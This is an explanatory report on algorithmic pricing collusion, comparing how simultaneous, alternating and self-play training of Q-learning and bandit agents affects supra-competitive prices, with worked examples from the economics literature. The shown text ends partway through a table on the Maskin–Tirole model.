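# Whether Alternating or Simultaneous Training of Interacting Agents Breeds Collusion

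## What is being compared: moves, updates and retraining

When two or more learning agents train against one another, each agent's reward depends on the others' behavior, which changes as they learn. The update schedule is the order in which the agents' strategies change through learning. In simultaneous training, all the agents learn in the same period. In alternating training, they take turns, each learning while the others stay fixed. A turn may last a single step or continue until the learner can no longer improve its reward, a procedure called alternating best response. In population training, each agent meets many partners, or stored past versions of them, instead of the same opponent throughout. An experimenter can choose the schedule in a laboratory, but in a market it results from the separate decisions of firms that may know nothing about each other's software.

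Pricing programs are the best-studied case. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, cite an estimate that algorithms helped set prices for about a third of the 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon in 2015. Several research groups have found that simple learning programs can settle on prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate or having any means of communicating. Researchers disagree about whether and how the update schedule contributes to this. Some think simultaneous learning is the danger, since agents that change together may drift together. Others are more concerned about alternating updates, because an agent that stays fixed for a while gives its rival something definite to respond to. A third group thinks the schedule matters less than what the agents observe and how they explore. Part of the disagreement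 is over terminology, because "synchronous" and "asynchronous" have at least four meanings in this literature.

### A market with two prices

The smallest model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. As a market, it has two sellers who each choose a high or a low price. One seller's payoffs are:

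| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller prices high** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Seller prices low** | T = 4 | P = 1 |

The low price earns exactly 1 more than the high price in either column. The only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither seller can gain by changing alone, is therefore for both to price low. This also gives them the lowest combined payoff, 2, compared with 4 when one undercuts the other and 6 when both price high. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) studies the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, and dividing the payoffs above by 4 gives one case of its model.

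Most simulations use a richer model, Bertrand competition, in which sellers choose from a range of prices and customers respond. It has two benchmarks. At the Nash price, as *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) defines it, each seller's price is the best reply to the other's; the monopoly price maximises their joint profit. The standard version comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. The two products differ somewhat, so the dearer seller loses some customers and keeps others, and customers may also buy nothing. Seller 1's share of demand at prices $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

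$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

Each unit costs 1 to make. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) gives the Nash price in this market as 1.4729 and the monopoly price as 1.9250. A supra-competitive price is any price above the Nash price of the one-shot game, so here a seller can charge 47 percent over cost and still be competing. Competition bites harder when the products are identical and every buyer goes to the cheaper seller. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, use a market of that type with a unit cost of 2 and buyers who will pay up to 10. The monopoly price is 10, and the Nash prices are 2.03 and 2.13. (There are two because sellers must pick from a grid of 100 prices.)

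### The collusion index

To compare markets with such different prices, researchers measure how much of the available extra profit the sellers capture:

$$\text{collusion index} = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

The index is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at monopoly. In the two-price market, the competitive payoff is 1 and the monopoly payoff is 3, so an average payoff of 2.5 gives an index of (2.5 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.75. Two sellers reach 0.75 if they both price high in three rounds out of four and both price low in the fourth.

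Because the index averages over the two sellers, it can have the same value in quite different situations. Suppose one seller always undercuts a rival that never reacts. They earn 4 and 0, an average of 2, so the index is 0.5, the same as for two sellers who both price high half the time. The first case is exploitation, in which one agent gains at the other's expense because it learns faster, learns later or anticipates the other's learning. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at each seller's payoff separately.

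The index also measures profit, which does not rise in proportion to price. In the baseline runs of *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, the average price was 1.6461, about 38 percent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Two sellers both charging that price would have a collusion index of about 0.57, because profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and flattens near the monopoly price. Very small index values mean little, since Calvano and colleagues note that the price grid alone can produce an index of about 0.12 in their market when the nearest available price is just above the true Nash price.

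### How the agents learn

The workhorse of this research is Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. The agent keeps a table with a value Q for each action in each state, where the state is whatever the agent remembers, for instance last round's prices. After it takes action *a* in state *s*, earns profit π and arrives in state *s′*, it revises one entry of the table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

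The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much new experience changes the old estimate. The discount factor δ sets how much weight future profit gets; at δ = 0, only profit from the current round counts.

Suppose a seller in the two-price market has no memory, δ = 0 and α = 0.1, and currently values the high price at 3 and the low price at 2. If it prices high and its rival undercuts it, it earns 0, and its value for the high price drops to 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Its value for the low price stays at 2 because it did not try that price. After four such rounds, its value for the high price is 1.97, which is below 2, so it switches to the low price.

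An agent that always took the action with the highest value might never find out that another was better, so it has to explore. Calvano and colleagues use the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent picks a random price with probability ε and otherwise picks the price with the highest value, and ε shrinks over time. Asker and colleagues start every value above any profit the market can yield, so a price's value falls once the agent tries it, and the agent moves on to the next. Learning is slow with both methods. With 15 prices and a memory of one round, the table of values in the Calvano experiments has 3,375 entries, and at the midpoint of the settings they tried, the agents took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle.

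Under certain conditions on exploration and learning rate, Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best strategy for a single agent in an environment whose rules do not change. The guarantee no longer holds when a rival is also learning, because the same price in the same state earns different profits as the rival changes. It holds again if the rival's strategy is fixed and the learner can observe whatever the rival's price depends on. The basic reason to expect the training schedule to matter is that the rival's strategy changes while the agent learns in simultaneous training but stays fixed in alternating training.

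A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a fixed strategy of the rival. In a single round of the two-price market, the best response is always the low price, but over many rounds it may be the high price if the rival reacts to price cuts.

A gradient step is a smaller change, in which the learner shifts its strategy slightly in the direction that raises its payoff fastest, given what the rival is doing now. If a seller prices high with probability *x* and its rival does so with probability *y*, the payoffs above give the seller an expected 1 + 3*y* − *x* per round. Pricing high therefore lowers the seller's payoff by 1, whatever the rival does. Exact gradient steps push *x* down at the same rate under any schedule, so two memoryless sellers end up at the low price no matter who learns first. The schedule can change the outcome of this game only through something the formula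 leaves out, such as memory, errors in the estimated values, or foresight of the other's learning.

An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, assuming the rival's actions stayed the same. In the two-price market the best action is the low price, so a seller's regret is the number of rounds in which it priced high. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, call an algorithm "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In this market, such an algorithm must price low in almost every round. Pricing high counts as regret even when it was no mistake because the rival would have answered a price cut with cuts of its own.

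Self-play means training an agent against a copy of itself, so that one update changes both sides. Some economists use the term more loosely. When Bichler and colleagues describe Q-learning "under self-play", they mean two sellers that run the same algorithm, each with its own Q-table and experience.

### Four kinds of timing

Move timing concerns when agents act within the game. In the Calvano model, both sellers set their prices simultaneously. Much of the earlier simulation work followed a model by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, in which sellers take turns setting a price that lasts two periods, each responding only to its rival's current price. Move timing does not determine when the agents learn. Two Q-learners can take turns moving while both update their tables throughout, which is simultaneous training in a turn-taking game.

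The update schedule concerns only learning, and the retraining test in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) changes it without changing the game. Two pricing agents first learn together until their behaviour settles. Courthoud then freezes one, resets the other's exploration to its starting level, and lets that second agent learn again to see whether it finds a more profitable strategy.

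Deployed agents also differ in whether they are still learning when they meet real customers and rivals, and in whether those rivals are the ones they trained with. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) distinguishes off-line training in a simulation from on-line learning in the market, where every experiment costs money because the firm must charge a price its program currently rates as inferior. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) examines whether collusive strategies survive the move from the training environment to the market. Firms also start at different dates. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) opens with an example in which a manager adopts a learning program without knowing that the competitor has recently done the same.

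In counterfactual updating, an agent also learns from what untried actions would have earned. The rule above updates only the value of the price actually charged, whereas a counterfactual learner updates the value of every price in the same step, holding the rival's price fixed. Asker and colleagues call this "synchronous" updating, though it has little to do with timing. To do it exactly, the agent must see the rival's price and know how customers respond.

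The seller from the earlier example values the high price at 3 and the low price at 2, but this time both sellers keep pricing high. Without counterfactuals, its values never change, and it will price high for ever unless it explores. With counterfactuals, it calculates each round that the low price would have earned 4. Its value for the low price rises from 2 to 2.2, then to 2.38, and passes 3 after seven rounds, and the seller then undercuts. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) and *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) adopt Asker's vocabulary.

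Two more usages add to the confusion. Douglas and colleagues take the rounds in which an agent chose a given action and call the share in which its rival chose the same action "synchronicity". If a seller priced high in seven rounds and the rival matched it in four of them, its synchronicity for the high price is 4/7. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, give each seller a random clock for repricing. Whenever one seller reprices, the other also reprices with probability *q*, so they always reprice together at *q* = 1 and independently at *q* = 0. Each seller revises its table when it reprices, so changing *q* changes the timing of both moves and learning steps.

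| Work | Its word | What the word means there | Kind of timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asker and colleagues | Synchronous / asynchronous updating | The agent revises the value of every price / only of the price it charged | Counterfactual updating |
| Courthoud | Synchronous / asynchronous learning | Both agents learn in the same period / one learns while the other does not | Update schedule |
| Douglas and colleagues | Synchronicity | How often the rival takes the same action in the same round | None; it is a pattern in the play |
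| Conjeaud and colleagues | Synchrony / asynchrony | Both sellers reprice at the same moment / at separate random moments | Move timing, with learning steps tied to it |

The 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues is "asynchronous" in Asker's sense, because the agents learn only from prices they charged, but "synchronous" in Courthoud's sense and in Conjeaud's, because both agents learn throughout and change prices at the same time. A reader who relied on the labels alone could cite the same result for and against the claim that synchrony leads to collusion. Courthoud and Conjeaud both warn in footnotes that they use the terms differently from Asker.

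### Two meanings of collusion

In the broad sense, collusion is an outcome in which prices stay above the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues use this sense when they define algorithmic collusion as persistent supra-competitive outcomes that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. They cite the argument that these prices harm consumers whatever mechanism causes them.

Harrington defines collusion more narrowly, as firms' use of a strategy that rewards a firm for keeping its price high and punishes it for cutting. A simple version for the two-price market is to price high until someone cuts, then price low forever. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, a seller that keeps to the high price against such a rival earns a discounted profit of 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60. If it undercuts, it gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 23. Undercutting pays only when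 δ is below 1/3. High prices alone do not prove collusion, since they could also result from a government price floor, as Harrington points out. Calvano and colleagues add that the distinction matters in practice because firms would soon drop a program that kept prices high only through poor optimisation, so it would hardly become a matter for antitrust.

*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) supplied the terms that much of the field now uses. Collusion is genuine when agents avoid cutting prices because a cut would bring retaliation, and spurious when they avoid it only because they have failed to discover that a cut would be profitable. The usual test is to force one agent to cut its price and watch what follows. Under genuine collusion, prices stay low for a while and then both agents raise them again. Some cases are hard to classify. Courthoud's agents can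 see only their own past prices, yet after a forced cut, the agent that made it lowers its price further, at its own expense, before returning to the old level. This fits the wording of Harrington's definition, although the rival does nothing.

Neither meaning of collusion matches the legal one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, requires an agreement, and courts usually look for evidence that the firms communicated. Harrington concludes that pricing programs that come to collude on their own do not violate Section 1.

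Agents with no memory cannot punish a rival for what it did last round. For the memoryless agents in Asker, Douglas and part of the Conjeaud study, "collusion" can therefore only mean the outcome, and any collusion among them is spurious. In this report, "collusion" on its own also means the outcome, a collusion index clearly above 0. "Genuine" applies only where researchers have examined the strategies and found punishment that makes a price cut unprofitable.

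## The case that learning at the same time breeds collusion

Suppose one seller in the two-price market learns while its rival's price stays fixed. The low price earns 1 more whatever the rival charges, so a memoryless Q-learner that keeps trying both prices will settle on it. The rival will do the same when its turn comes, so memoryless sellers that take turns learning to completion end up competing. But if the same two sellers learn simultaneously, they can spend most of their time at the high price.

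When two agents' prices move in step, neither gets much evidence of what it would earn by cutting its price while the rival's stays high, so both underestimate that profit. Agents learning at the same time can also discover high prices together. A seller learning alone against a low-pricing rival would gain nothing by trying a high price, because that price is profitable only if the rival charges it too. Agents with memory may then learn to punish price cuts, which stabilizes the high prices they found by chance.

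### How two sellers drift up together

Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call the memoryless version "spontaneous coupling". Take two sellers with a learning rate of 0.1 and no concern for future profit, who both start by valuing the low price at 3 and the high price at 2. Both charge the low price and each earn 1, so their value for it falls to 2.8, then 2.62, and after seven rounds to 1.957. Because this is below 2, both switch to the high price in the same round and each earn 3. Their value for the high price then climbs towards 3, while their value for the low price stays at 1.957 because neither is trying it.

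If only one of them had switched, it would have earned 0. Its value for the high price would have dropped from 2 to 1.8, below the low price's value of 1.957, and it would have gone back to the low price. The sellers would also have kept competing if both had started with a value below 1 for the high price, because mutual low pricing could never have brought the low price's value below that.

Exploration can teach a seller to undercut, because trying the low price against a high-pricing rival earns it 4. Each trial moves its value for the low price a tenth of the way towards 4, and seven trials raise it from 1.957 to 3.02. A seller with an exploration rate of 10 percent picks the low price by chance once in 20 rounds, so seven trials take about 140 rounds, after which it undercuts on purpose. The table below follows two sellers from this point, with seller A's value for the low price at 3.02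 and seller B's at 2.90. It shows their values at the start of each round, and neither seller explores any further.

| Round | A: value of high / low | B: value of high / low | A's price | B's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 / 3.02 | 3.00 / 2.90 | low | high |
| 2 | 3.00 / 3.12 | 2.70 / 2.90 | low | low |
| 3 | 3.00 / 2.91 | 2.70 / 2.71 | high | low |
| 4 | 2.70 / 2.91 | 2.70 / 2.84 | low | low |
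| 5 | 2.70 / 2.72 | 2.70 / 2.66 | low | high |
| 6 | 2.70 / 2.84 | 2.43 / 2.66 | low | low |
| 7 | 2.70 / 2.66 | 2.43 / 2.49 | high | low |
| 8 | 2.43 / 2.66 | 2.43 / 2.64 | low | low |
| 9 | 2.43 / 2.49 | 2.43 / 2.48 | low | low |
| 10 | 2.43 / 2.34 | 2.43 / 2.33 | high | high |

Seller B loses a round's profit to the price cut, then cuts its own price. In rounds 3, 5 and 7, one seller returns to the high price alone, earns nothing and lowers the value it assigns to that price by a tenth. These failed attempts bring the two sellers' values closer together, until in round 10 both rate the high price above the low one and start another long spell of high prices. Neither seller has a record of who cut first, so the price war only resembles punishment.

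The cycle arises because each seller learns about the two prices at different speeds. A seller revises its value for the price it currently favours in almost every round, but revises its value for the other price only when it explores. During a price war, the value of the low price therefore falls fast, while the value of the high price still reflects the time when both sellers charged it. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that sellers who learn about both prices at the same speed always end up at the low one. Counterfactual updating is one way to make the speeds equal.

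They also work out how much exploration it takes to prevent coupling. In their game, two players each decide whether to put $2 into a shared pool, which grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. At *g* = 1.5, subtracting 1.5 from every payoff and doubling the result gives exactly the two-price market. They replace the random learning process with its average path, a good approximation when updates are small and frequent. If both players start with the same values, coupling is possible only when the exploration rate ε is below

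$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

For the two-price market this threshold is 0.42, far above the exploration rates of 0.1 or less that are usual in such experiments. At ε = 0.1, their formulas imply that coupled sellers prefer the high price 97 percent of the time, which gives a collusion index of about 0.92. Some starting values still lead to competition at that rate.

The proof requires the sellers to start with equal values. If they don't, the equations behave chaotically, although the values still fluctuate around a similar point. The failed attempts in the table suggest why sellers with different values tend to be drawn back together.

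Coupled agents need not take the same action. Banchio and Mantegazza also simulated two advertisers bidding on three search keywords, one neutral and one tied to each advertiser's brand. Bidding on all three was a dominant strategy (the best choice whatever the other advertiser did), and in more than half of the 50 simulations both advertisers ended up doing so. In 18 simulations, however, the advertisers stopped bidding on each other's brand keywords, which doubled each one's expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 per round. Occasionally, one advertiser learned that it could gain by bidding on the other's keyword. Both then bid on everything for a while, earned less, and returned to dividing the market.

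### Price experiments that line up

Sellers can also be misled if they run their price experiments at the same time. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, simulated two sellers that each look for their best price as if they had no competitor. Both use an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which scores each price by adding a bonus to the average profit that price has earned. The bonus is larger for prices the seller has tried less often. The seller charges the price with the highest score, so the bonus makes it explore without any deliberate randomness.

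Costs in this market are zero, and seller 1's demand at prices $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$d_1 = 0.48 - 0.9\,p_1 + 0.6\,p_2$$

The Nash price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. Suppose the rival's price varies independently around 0.40. On average, the seller then faces a demand of 0.72 − 0.9*p*, and its profit peaks at a price of 0.40. If the rival's price always equals the seller's, the seller's demand appears to be 0.48 − 0.3*p*. Customers seem only a third as sensitive to price, because the rival's price rises whenever the seller's does, and profit peaks at 0.80. The seller cannot correct the mistake because it does not observe the rival's price. According to the paper's online appendix, it cannot tell the rival's influence from random noise in demand.

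Hansen and colleagues ran the market for two million rounds at different levels of noise, with 91 possible prices. When noise was much larger than the effect of price on profit, the sellers ended up at the Nash price. When there was little noise, the result was statistically indistinguishable from monopoly. As noise fell, the share of simulations in which the two final prices were within a cent of each other rose from 3 to 69 percent. Two copies of the same algorithm make the same choices if they see similar profits, and noise gives them different profits to react to.

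Two further experiments separated correlation from the other features of the market. In the first, the sellers picked a random price 1 percent of the time and otherwise the price with the best average profit, and prices stayed at the Nash level regardless of the noise. In the second, one UCB seller faced a rival that matched its price, and prices reached the monopoly level regardless of the noise. The second experiment strengthens the explanation that correlation raises prices, but it weakens the case against simultaneous training itself, because price matching also correlates prices and only one of the two sellers was learning.

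Hansen and colleagues also re-examined Amazon price data and argue that its correlations are consistent with their simulations. This evidence is weak support, since sellers with common costs would also tend to move their prices together.

### How much randomness prevents it

Douglas and colleagues turned this observation about randomness into theorems. Their agents are bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly from a set of actions and learn only from their own payoffs. Each agent values a price at the average payoff it has earned there. Which price has the higher average depends on synchronicity, the share of the time that the rival matches the agent when it chooses a given price. In the two-price market, the high price has the higher average when the agent's synchronicities for the two prices add up to more than 4/3.

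Suppose the rival matches an agent's price in seven rounds out of ten, whichever price the agent sets. The high price then earns an average of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and the low price 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9, so the agent favours the high price. If the rival matches it in only six rounds out of ten, the averages are 1.8 and 2.2, and the agent favours the low price. When the two agents choose independently, the rival's matching rates at the high and low prices add up to 1, and the low price always averages more. Douglas and colleagues show that the same is true in every prisoner's dilemma, so memoryless agents of this kind can collude only if their actions are positively correlated.

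Two copies of a deterministic algorithm that have had the same experience make the same choice, receive the same payoff and so continue to have the same experience. Each earns 3 when they both price high and 1 when they both price low, and neither ever earns the 4 that comes from undercutting the other. Douglas and colleagues prove that such agents always learn to collude. For UCB agents, the result still holds with random tie-breaking at the start, provided the exploration bonus is large enough.

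The opposite case is an agent that never reduces its exploration rate. Suppose two such agents both favour the high price and explore 10 percent of the time. Because they explore independently, the low price earns each of them an average of 3.85 in the long run, against 2.85 for the high price. They eventually learn this and switch to the low price. Douglas and colleagues conclude that agents of this type never learn to collude in the long run.

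This seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose sellers also explore at a constant rate and still price high most of the time. Part of the explanation is that Douglas and colleagues count agents as colluding only if both favour the high price in every round after some point, so a cycle with occasional price wars would not qualify. Their agents also weight all experience equally, whereas a Q-learner with a fixed learning rate forgets old experience. In their proof, they calculate the averages for each combination of favoured prices as if it lasted indefinitely, which gives less assurance about agents that keep moving between combinations. So "never" is best read as ruling out permanent collusion rather than long spells of high prices.

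Randomness also helps only if it is independent. Douglas and colleagues describe two programs that price high 99 percent of the time in even rounds and 51 percent in odd ones. Both choose randomly in every round, but their chances of pricing high rise and fall together, and with some payoffs that is enough to make the high price look better.

Most practical algorithms fall in between, since they explore a lot at first and less later. These agents sometimes collude. In one simple design, each agent chooses prices at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to the price with the better average payoff. The agents collude only if their random choices happen to coincide often enough to mislead both. For the two-price market, Douglas and colleagues roughly estimate the probability of this at about 6 percent after 50 rounds of exploration and 0.4 percent after 100.

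When exploration fades gradually, exploring for longer does not have the same effect. The agents favour the low price early on, and as they explore less, their average payoff from it falls towards what mutual low pricing pays. Their average payoff from the high price is around 0.75, because it comes mostly from early trials, which the rival matched about a quarter of the time. Mutual low pricing pays 1 in the two-price market, which is more than 0.75, so the agents will usually keep competing. If it paid only 0.5, the high price would look better and they would probably switch to it together. Fierce competition early in training can therefore lead to collusion later.

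### Learners that remember the last round

None of these agents has the memory it would need to retaliate, but the two Q-learning sellers that Calvano and colleagues placed in the standard market remembered the last round. Each seller had its own table of values. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions with each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. A session ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. Sessions lasted from about 400,000 rounds to several million, depending on the exploration schedule.

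The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all the combinations of settings, and 0.85 in the one studied most closely. In about half of the sessions with that combination, each seller's strategy was an exact best response to the other's along the path of play. In the rest, the sellers came close. Averaged over all the sessions, they gave up 0.2 percent in profit.

Calvano and colleagues then tested for punishment by forcing one seller to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its price too, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the original cut. The price war made the cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. After a small cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. A system that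 merely drifted back to its resting point would not do that, so the pattern looks like punishment. By the definition Harrington uses, this is collusion.

For sellers without memory, the index was only slightly above the 0.12 that the price grid alone can produce. For sellers with memory but a discount factor of 0.35, which makes future punishment matter little, it was 0.16. These results support the claim that the sellers collude by means of punishment. They also show that coupling is not automatic, since two sellers without memory came close to competing even though they learned at the same time. These sellers explored for hundreds of thousands of rounds, and their exploration eventually faded to nothing. When Calvano and colleagues gave sellers with memory very high starting values and no random exploration, the sellers colluded almost perfectly, much as the deterministic bandits do.

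Breaking up the pairs gave the strongest sign in this experiment that learning together matters. Calvano and colleagues took sellers that had finished learning, matched them with new partners from other sessions, and switched exploration off. The collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so each seller had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular partner. As the new pairs continued to learn, the index rose again in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to its old level. But both sellers learned simultaneously in all of these sessions, so the experiment cannot show how high the index would have been if they had taken turns. Retraining one seller while the other stays frozen is a more direct test.

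### A proof for self-play

The Calvano experiment shows where the sellers end up but not how they get there. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that a simpler pair of learners can go from unconditional competition to a strategy that punishes price cuts. Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma, remember the last round and share one table of values, so this is self-play in the strict sense. Translated into prices, the agents pass through three strategies:

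| Last round | Always defect | Lose-shift | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both priced low | low | high | high |
| Both priced high | low | low | high |
| One high, one low | low | low | low |

Under win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, a seller repeats its price if it earned 3 or 4 and changes it if it earned 0 or 1. Two such sellers keep pricing high. If one undercuts, both price low in the next round and then return to the high price. The seller that undercut earns 4 and then 1 instead of 3 and 3, so undercutting is unprofitable if the discount factor δ is above 0.5.

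Suppose δ is 0.6, the learning rate is 0.1 and there is no exploration. The table initially favours the low price in every situation. The values for the low and high price are 5 and 4 after a round of mutual low pricing, and 6.5 and 6 after a round of mutual high pricing. The sellers therefore begin by pricing low in every round, which is worth only 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 in the long run. The low price's value after mutual low pricing falls from 5 towards 2.5, and drops below 4 after 13 rounds. Both sellers then respond to mutual low pricing with the high price, which means they have switched from always-defect to lose-shift.

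Lose-shift makes both sellers alternate between the high price, which earns them 3 each, and the low price, which earns them 1 each. They return to the low price because it still has the higher value in the table after mutual high pricing. Each time they do, that value falls, first from 6.5 to 6.21 and then to 5.96, which is below 6, the value of staying high. From that round on, both sellers price high, and the value of doing so rises towards 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5. The whole process takes 17 rounds.

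It depends on the starting values. Write R for the payoff from mutual high pricing, P for the payoff from mutual low pricing, and *V* for the value of alternating between the two, beginning with a low round. The main condition is

$$\frac{P}{1-\delta} \;<\; Q(\text{high after both low}) \;<\; V \;<\; Q(\text{high after both high}) \;<\; \frac{R}{1-\delta}$$

In the example, the three limits are 2.5, 4.375 and 7.5, and the two starting values are 4 and 6. The lower limit makes the sellers eventually abandon constant low pricing. The condition on *V* ensures that staying high comes to look better than alternating, and the upper limit keeps the sellers at the high price once they reach it. The value of pricing low after mutual low pricing must also start below that of pricing high after mutual high pricing. In simulations that broke one of the conditions, the sellers did not reach win-stay,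 lose-shift.

Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to sellers that explore. If the exploration rate and the learning rate are small enough, the sellers very probably reach either the lose-shift strategy or win-stay, lose-shift. In simulations where the sellers picked the lower-valued price 20 percent of the time, none learned to cooperate. They also replaced the table with a small neural network, trained it against a random opponent for 500 steps and then let it play against itself. The network began by always defecting and reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 steps.

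The proof depends heavily on the shared table. With no exploration, both sellers look up the same entry and choose the same price, so neither ever earns 4 by undercutting the other or raises its price alone. Two separate tables with identical starting values would behave the same way, because they would receive identical updates. The proof runs into difficulty when the sellers start from different values or explore independently, because one might then raise its price first, earn 0 and lower it again. Bertrand and colleagues call the self-play assumption the major limitation of their analysis and say it is currently crucial to both theorems.

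### Sellers that are not identical

A sceptic could object that real competitors do not share a table of values and may not even use the same algorithm. If collusion needed such a close match, it would matter little outside the laboratory.

There is fairly clear evidence that agents with separate tables can learn to collude. The sellers in the Calvano experiment had their own tables and explored independently, and they still learned to punish price cuts. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two separate learners in the same game as Bertrand and colleagues, also with a memory of one round. They found that a high weight on future rewards, a low exploration rate, a small learning rate and the random fluctuations of the learning process itself all help cooperation. According to Bertrand and colleagues, the agents in that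 study cooperate most of the time but keep moving between several strategies, and on average mostly play win-stay, lose-shift. Separate learners can thus reach the strategy in the theorem, but without the theorem's guarantee that they will stay there.

How often two learners cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma depends heavily on their learning rates and discount factors. A chart in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) maps their behaviour across these settings, with one region of high cooperation, one of low cooperation and one where both always defect.

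Differences between sellers reduce collusion without eliminating it, as does adding more sellers. When Calvano and colleagues lowered one seller's unit cost from 1 to 0.5, the collusion index fell from 0.85 to 0.76, and at a cost of 0.25 it was 0.71. With three identical sellers the index was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56. Douglas and colleagues gave two UCB agents exploration bonuses of different sizes, which breaks the symmetry that their proof relies on. Collusion then occurred in 41.3 percent of 73,000 simulated games with randomly chosen payoffs, rather than in all of them. Small changes in the settings could change whether a game ended in collusion, with no obvious pattern.

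They also let one agent start up to 99 rounds before the other, as might happen if one firm adopted its software earlier. Collusion occurred in 37.7 percent of 71,000 games. The rate was 38.6 percent for the shortest delays and 36.0 percent for the longest, so the length of the head start made little difference. Learners of this kind can therefore collude without starting together, although both were learning in every round once the second had started. Giving sellers separate random clocks throughout training disrupts their timing more.

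Identical algorithms may not be rare in practice. Douglas and colleagues point out that competing firms can get their pricing software from the same supplier. Two copies of the same software would tend to respond the same way to the same conditions, even if the supplier did not intend to raise prices and the copies never exchanged information.

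## The case that taking turns breeds collusion

Taking turns looked safe for memoryless sellers because each learned against a fixed price, and the best reply to a fixed price is usually to undercut it. But a seller with memory can vary its price even when it isn't learning. Suppose one seller in the two-price market always copies its rival's last price while the rival learns. The rival earns 1 per round if it always prices low, an average of 2 if it alternates, and 3 if it always prices high. If its discount factor is above 1/3, it does best by always pricing high. A Q-learner can discover this because its opponent follows the same rule throughout.

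The case against taking turns rests on commitment of this kind. The agent that goes first can't change its choice for a while, so the next agent can rely on it. When both learn at once, one agent may change its behavior and remove the reward for a high price before the other has learned to pursue it. Commitments range from a price that lasts two periods to a program that a firm leaves running for months. Much of the research on them concerns taking turns at setting prices rather than at learning.

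### Prices that last two periods

The classic model of turn-taking in prices comes from Maskin and Tirole's *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988). Each price lasts two periods, and a seller chooses it based only on the rival's current price. The products are identical, so every buyer goes to the cheaper seller. The sellers do not learn. Maskin and Tirole look for equilibria, which are pairs of reactions in which each seller's reaction is the best one whatever price it faces.

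If the same sellers chose their prices simultaneously and could not react to past prices, competition would push the price down to cost. When they take turns, the price cannot stay at cost. A seller earning no profit loses nothing by raising its price. Because the raised price stays in place during the rival's turn, the rival can then profit by charging above cost too, which lets the first seller earn a profit on its next turn.

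Maskin and Tirole illustrate this with a market in which production is free, demand is 1 − *p* and there are seven possible prices. The table shows the total profit at each price, in units of 1/36, and two sets of reactions. Each set is an equilibrium if both sellers use it and care enough about the future.

| Rival's current price | Total profit at that price | Reaction in the stable-price equilibrium | Reaction in the cycling equilibrium |
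|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 9 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 8 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1/6 | 5 | 1/6 or 1/2, at random | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 5/6, at random |

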